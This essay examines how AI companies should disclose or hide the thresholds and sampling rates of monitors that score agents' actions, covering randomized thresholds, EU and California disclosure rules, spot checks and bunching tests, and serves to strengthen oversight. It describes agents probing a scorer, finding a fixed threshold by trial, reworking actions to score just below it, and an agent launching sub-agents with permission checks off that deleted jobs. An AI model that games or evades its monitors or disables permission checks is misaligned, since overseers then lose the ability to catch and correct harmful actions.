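In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key, which should be easy to change. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, partly because outsiders can find the flaws in a published design before an enemy uses them. For AI monitors, the principle is a reason to publish how the company calculates scores, what happens above the threshold and how well the monitor did in tests.

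Publishing the exact threshold has other advantages. A company that has announced a threshold of 80 cannot quietly raise it to 95 when its reviewers fall behind. Customers whose agents get stopped can also see which rule applied to them, which is fairer and more convenient.

A fixed threshold makes a poor secret key, although the usual reply treats it as one and says the company can publish everything else. A modern 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was. A threshold on a 100-point scale has only about a hundred possible values, and each attempt shows whether the threshold is higher or lower, so an agent can always find it within seven attempts. To work as a key, the threshold has to change before an agent can learn from its attempts, which means using a new threshold for every action if the monitor blocks in real time.

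Kerckhoffs's principle also suggests judging the rest of the design by whether the monitor would still work if the agent knew everything except the current draw. Anthropic concedes that its protections "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity". They would be less effective, for instance, if a skilled attacker or an earlier Claude model had planted detailed instructions in the training data, though the company considers this very unlikely. Obscurity may be acceptable while a company repairs known gaps, but the OpenAI agents that spent days investigating a scorer in July 2026 show why it should not be permanent.

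Outsiders can check a randomized threshold without seeing it in advance. At the start of a month, the company could draw all the thresholds it will need and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change completely if anyone altered a single entry. Nobody can work backward from the code to the thresholds. When the company releases the list at the end of the month, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the list didn't change. Releasing old draws doesn't help anyone predict the next ones, whereas an old fixed threshold may still be in use. But the company has to keep the list from the agent for a month.

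This arrangement would also make it harder for the company to abandon a random rule once it works, the temptation that Braverman and Garg identified. But a published fingerprint would commit the company only to its thresholds, not to reading the flags carefully, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may still stop taking flags seriously. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, which found that its staff had sometimes dismissed flags on training environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn) as false positives. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

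### Telling a regulator without telling the model

If a company publishes a monitor's threshold, the monitored model may learn it in training or find it in a web search. A coding agent may also come across the threshold in the software it maintains. Anthropic leaves the details of its known monitoring weaknesses out of the public version of its update for this reason. Publication is also hard to reverse, so starting with secrecy keeps both options open.

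A regulator or outside reviewer can receive the threshold confidentially. METR (2025) reviewed the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report, as well as the redactions themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of a later report that included five passages withheld from the public. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had cut text from its report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 because some passages would have increased the risk of misuse and others would have revealed commercial information without enough benefit to the public. Technical employees and an internal stress-testing team could read the full text, and the company planned to show it to some outside reviewers.

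Reviewers can learn more by testing a monitor than by reading its settings, because a threshold of 80 means little to an outsider who does not know what kinds of harmful action score below it. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring that Anthropic describes in its April update and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None were as severe as the ones the company already knew about.

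These reviews took place because the company agreed to them. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### What the EU and California let developers withhold

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) and *California SB 53* (2025) both let AI developers keep some safety details from the public. The Code applies to developers of general-purpose AI who choose to sign it. SB 53 is a state law that applies to developers of the most advanced models and puts additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

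| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Summaries of the developer's safety framework and of its report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The safety framework of each large developer, and a report on each new model |
| What a developer may withhold | Details that would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | Details it must withhold to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws |
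| What the authorities get | The full model report, with cuts only where national security law requires them | From large developers, confidential summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months |
| Further records | A detailed description of safety measures, available to the EU's AI Office on request | The unredacted text, which the developer keeps for five years |

Neither text mentions monitor thresholds. California requires large developers to explain the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but those thresholds apply to a whole model, not to the suspicion score of one action. A developer that wanted to keep its monitor threshold secret could probably do so under the exception for public safety or cybersecurity, but it would have to describe what it cut and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

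The EU's AI Office is better placed to check a monitor than California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries. Under the European Commission's code, the model report must describe every safety measure and its limitations, and the AI Office can ask for more detail. California's law requires developers to keep the unredacted text but does not say they must send it to the state. The EU code also includes AI models among possible "insider threats", which gives developers a reason to hide security settings from the models.

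The split between public principles and confidential details resembles the EU's treatment of halt thresholds on stock exchanges.

Voluntary reports may fall outside the California rule on explaining redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists one appendix in its table of contents only as redacted. The company says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from the report's contents, such as those of California's SB 53.

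### What Anthropic publishes about its monitors

Anthropic's April update describes which internal traffic its monitors examine. One monitor reads only what the model writes, while another also reads the prompts the model received.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Outputs only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Outputs only | 5% |
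| Actions by the most common agent software | Prompts and outputs | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and outputs | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompts and outputs | A further 0.02% |

The second monitor also checks everything that the first one flags. Anthropic's description of this system does not include the score at which either monitor raises a flag.

That score may matter less than the sampling rates, because a monitor can't catch an action it never scores, however low the threshold. If a monitor samples a quarter of an agent's actions independently, it has a 94 percent chance of examining at least one action in a task of ten. At a sampling rate of 0.2 percent, the chance is 2 percent for a task of ten actions and 18 percent for a task of 100.

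rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, points out that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating of misalignment risk all fell in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. An outsider could notice this only because the company had published its sampling rates. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

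Publishing the rates is also risky if they differ between kinds of traffic. They would then work like the announced crackdowns that Eeckhout and colleagues studied, which deter people only if they can't move to a less closely watched group. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. Narrowing the differences between the rates would make them safer to publish.

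### Responses that grow with the score

A company can make any single threshold matter less by responding in steps or on a sliding scale. It might log a mildly suspicious action, ask the agent to explain a more suspicious one, and send only the most suspicious to a reviewer.

Suppose every action that scores 80 or more waits an hour for review. An agent that reworks an action to score 79 instead of 81 saves the full hour. If every point above 50 adds two minutes of delay instead, the same change saves only four minutes, so the agent has little reason to make it. An action scoring 80 still waits an hour, but actions scoring between 50 and 80 now wait too, such as 30 minutes for a score of 65. The company would have to decide whether reducing the incentive to rework scores is worth those added delays.

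This argument comes from the tax models of notches. Drivers bunch modestly below the thresholds of Germany's stepped speeding fines, which suggests that dividing a penalty into steps does not entirely remove the incentive to stay just below a threshold. Serious interventions such as a shutdown also still need a threshold, and a delay may not deter an agent determined to send out a password file.

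### Random review of low-scoring actions

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the actions that the monitor passed. In the first example of a monitored agent, 15 harmful actions a week got past the monitor once the agent knew the threshold. If reviewers read a random 100 of the 9,895 actions that raise no alarm each week, they have about a 14 percent chance of finding at least one of the 15 in a given week, and a 78 percent chance within ten weeks. This roughly doubles the number of weekly reviews, from 105 to 205.

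Reviewers are more likely to find reworked actions if they concentrate on scores just below the threshold. Suppose 250 actions score in the seventies, including 10 that the agent reworked. Reading 50 of the 250 at random gives about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10. But an agent that aims well below the threshold would score lower than this, so reviewers should continue to read some actions from the whole range.

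Raising the chance of review steadily with the score is mathematically the same as drawing the threshold at random. Suppose a company reviews no actions that score below 40 and all actions that score above 80, and the chance of review rises evenly in between. An action scoring 60 then has a 50 percent chance of review, just as it would if the company drew the threshold at random between 40 and 80. A company that finds it awkward to tell customers that its threshold constantly changes could describe the same rule as spot checks that become more frequent as scores rise.

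Alm's laboratory subjects declared far less of their income under rare random audits than under a cutoff rule, which suggests that rare spot checks deter little by themselves. Random review is mainly useful for estimating what the monitor misses. Without it, the company in the example would see only that alarms had fallen and might conclude that the agent was behaving better.

Anthropic used this kind of check on the AI models that scored Mythos Preview's behavior in training and in tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the models' scores. They did not find many important misses.

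A random sample with no harmful actions gives only limited reassurance, because harmful actions may be rare. If reviewers read 300 random actions and find none that are harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That would be about 100 harmful actions in a week of 10,000.

### A second measure with different blind spots

Suppose a monitor misses 25 percent of harmful actions, and a second check misses 40 percent. If their misses are independent, only 10 percent of harmful actions escape both. If the second check misses everything that the monitor misses, 25 percent still escape, so the second check adds no protection.

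Two monitors built on the same AI model may well share blind spots. In April, both of Anthropic's monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6, though they read different material. By August, according to rud.is, the monitor that also reads prompts had moved to Opus 4.8, a newer model from the same company. A record of which files left the network or which jobs stopped running is more independent because it does not rely on an AI model's judgment.

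Such a record could have helped in an incident that rud.is describes. An employee whose AI use was outside the monitoring system gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company discovered the problem because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

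Of the changes discussed here, independent measurement has the best field evidence, which comes from the pollution audits in Gujarat and Zou's satellite data. But the Gujarat reform also changed who chose and paid the auditors, so its success may not be due to the rechecks alone, and the satellite data revealed pollution without preventing it. These results also apply to AI only by analogy. A factory cannot alter satellite data, but an agent with enough access might be able to alter the records that the company uses as its second measure.

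### Looking for bunching in the logs

A company that logs every score can run the same test on its agents that economists run on taxpayers. Suppose the company expects 80 actions a week to score from 75 to 79 and 50 to score from 80 to 84. If an agent moves 10 actions a week from the upper band to the lower one, the counts become 90 and 40. Chance could easily produce those counts in a single week. Over ten weeks, however, the counts would be 900 and 400 instead of the expected 800 and 500, which would almost never happen by chance.

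The expected counts should come from the company's own records, because the AI models that assign scores may give round numbers such as 75 and 80 more often. Changing the threshold is a better test. If the company moves it from 80 to 70 and the cluster moves from the high seventies to the high sixties, the agent is responding to the threshold. If the cluster stays where it was, the scoring probably causes it. This test also works with a secret threshold, where a cluster that moves with the threshold would be a sign that it is no longer secret.

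If a threshold is drawn from a range, the place to look for bunching is the bottom of that range. An agent that keeps a margin below the threshold may not bunch visibly, so the absence of bunching is weak evidence of good behavior.

Counting logged scores is easy, but finding out what the agents did can take a lot of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's search of past transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Even so, the company found a January incident only in August.

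Companies also have to keep the logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, for traffic from outside contractors, turned off both the blocking of dangerous biology requests and the logging of flags. The setting was in place from May 2025 to April 2026, and finding the dangerous requests later required going back to the raw transcripts. Companies that turn off blocking for some users should control scoring and logging with a separate setting.
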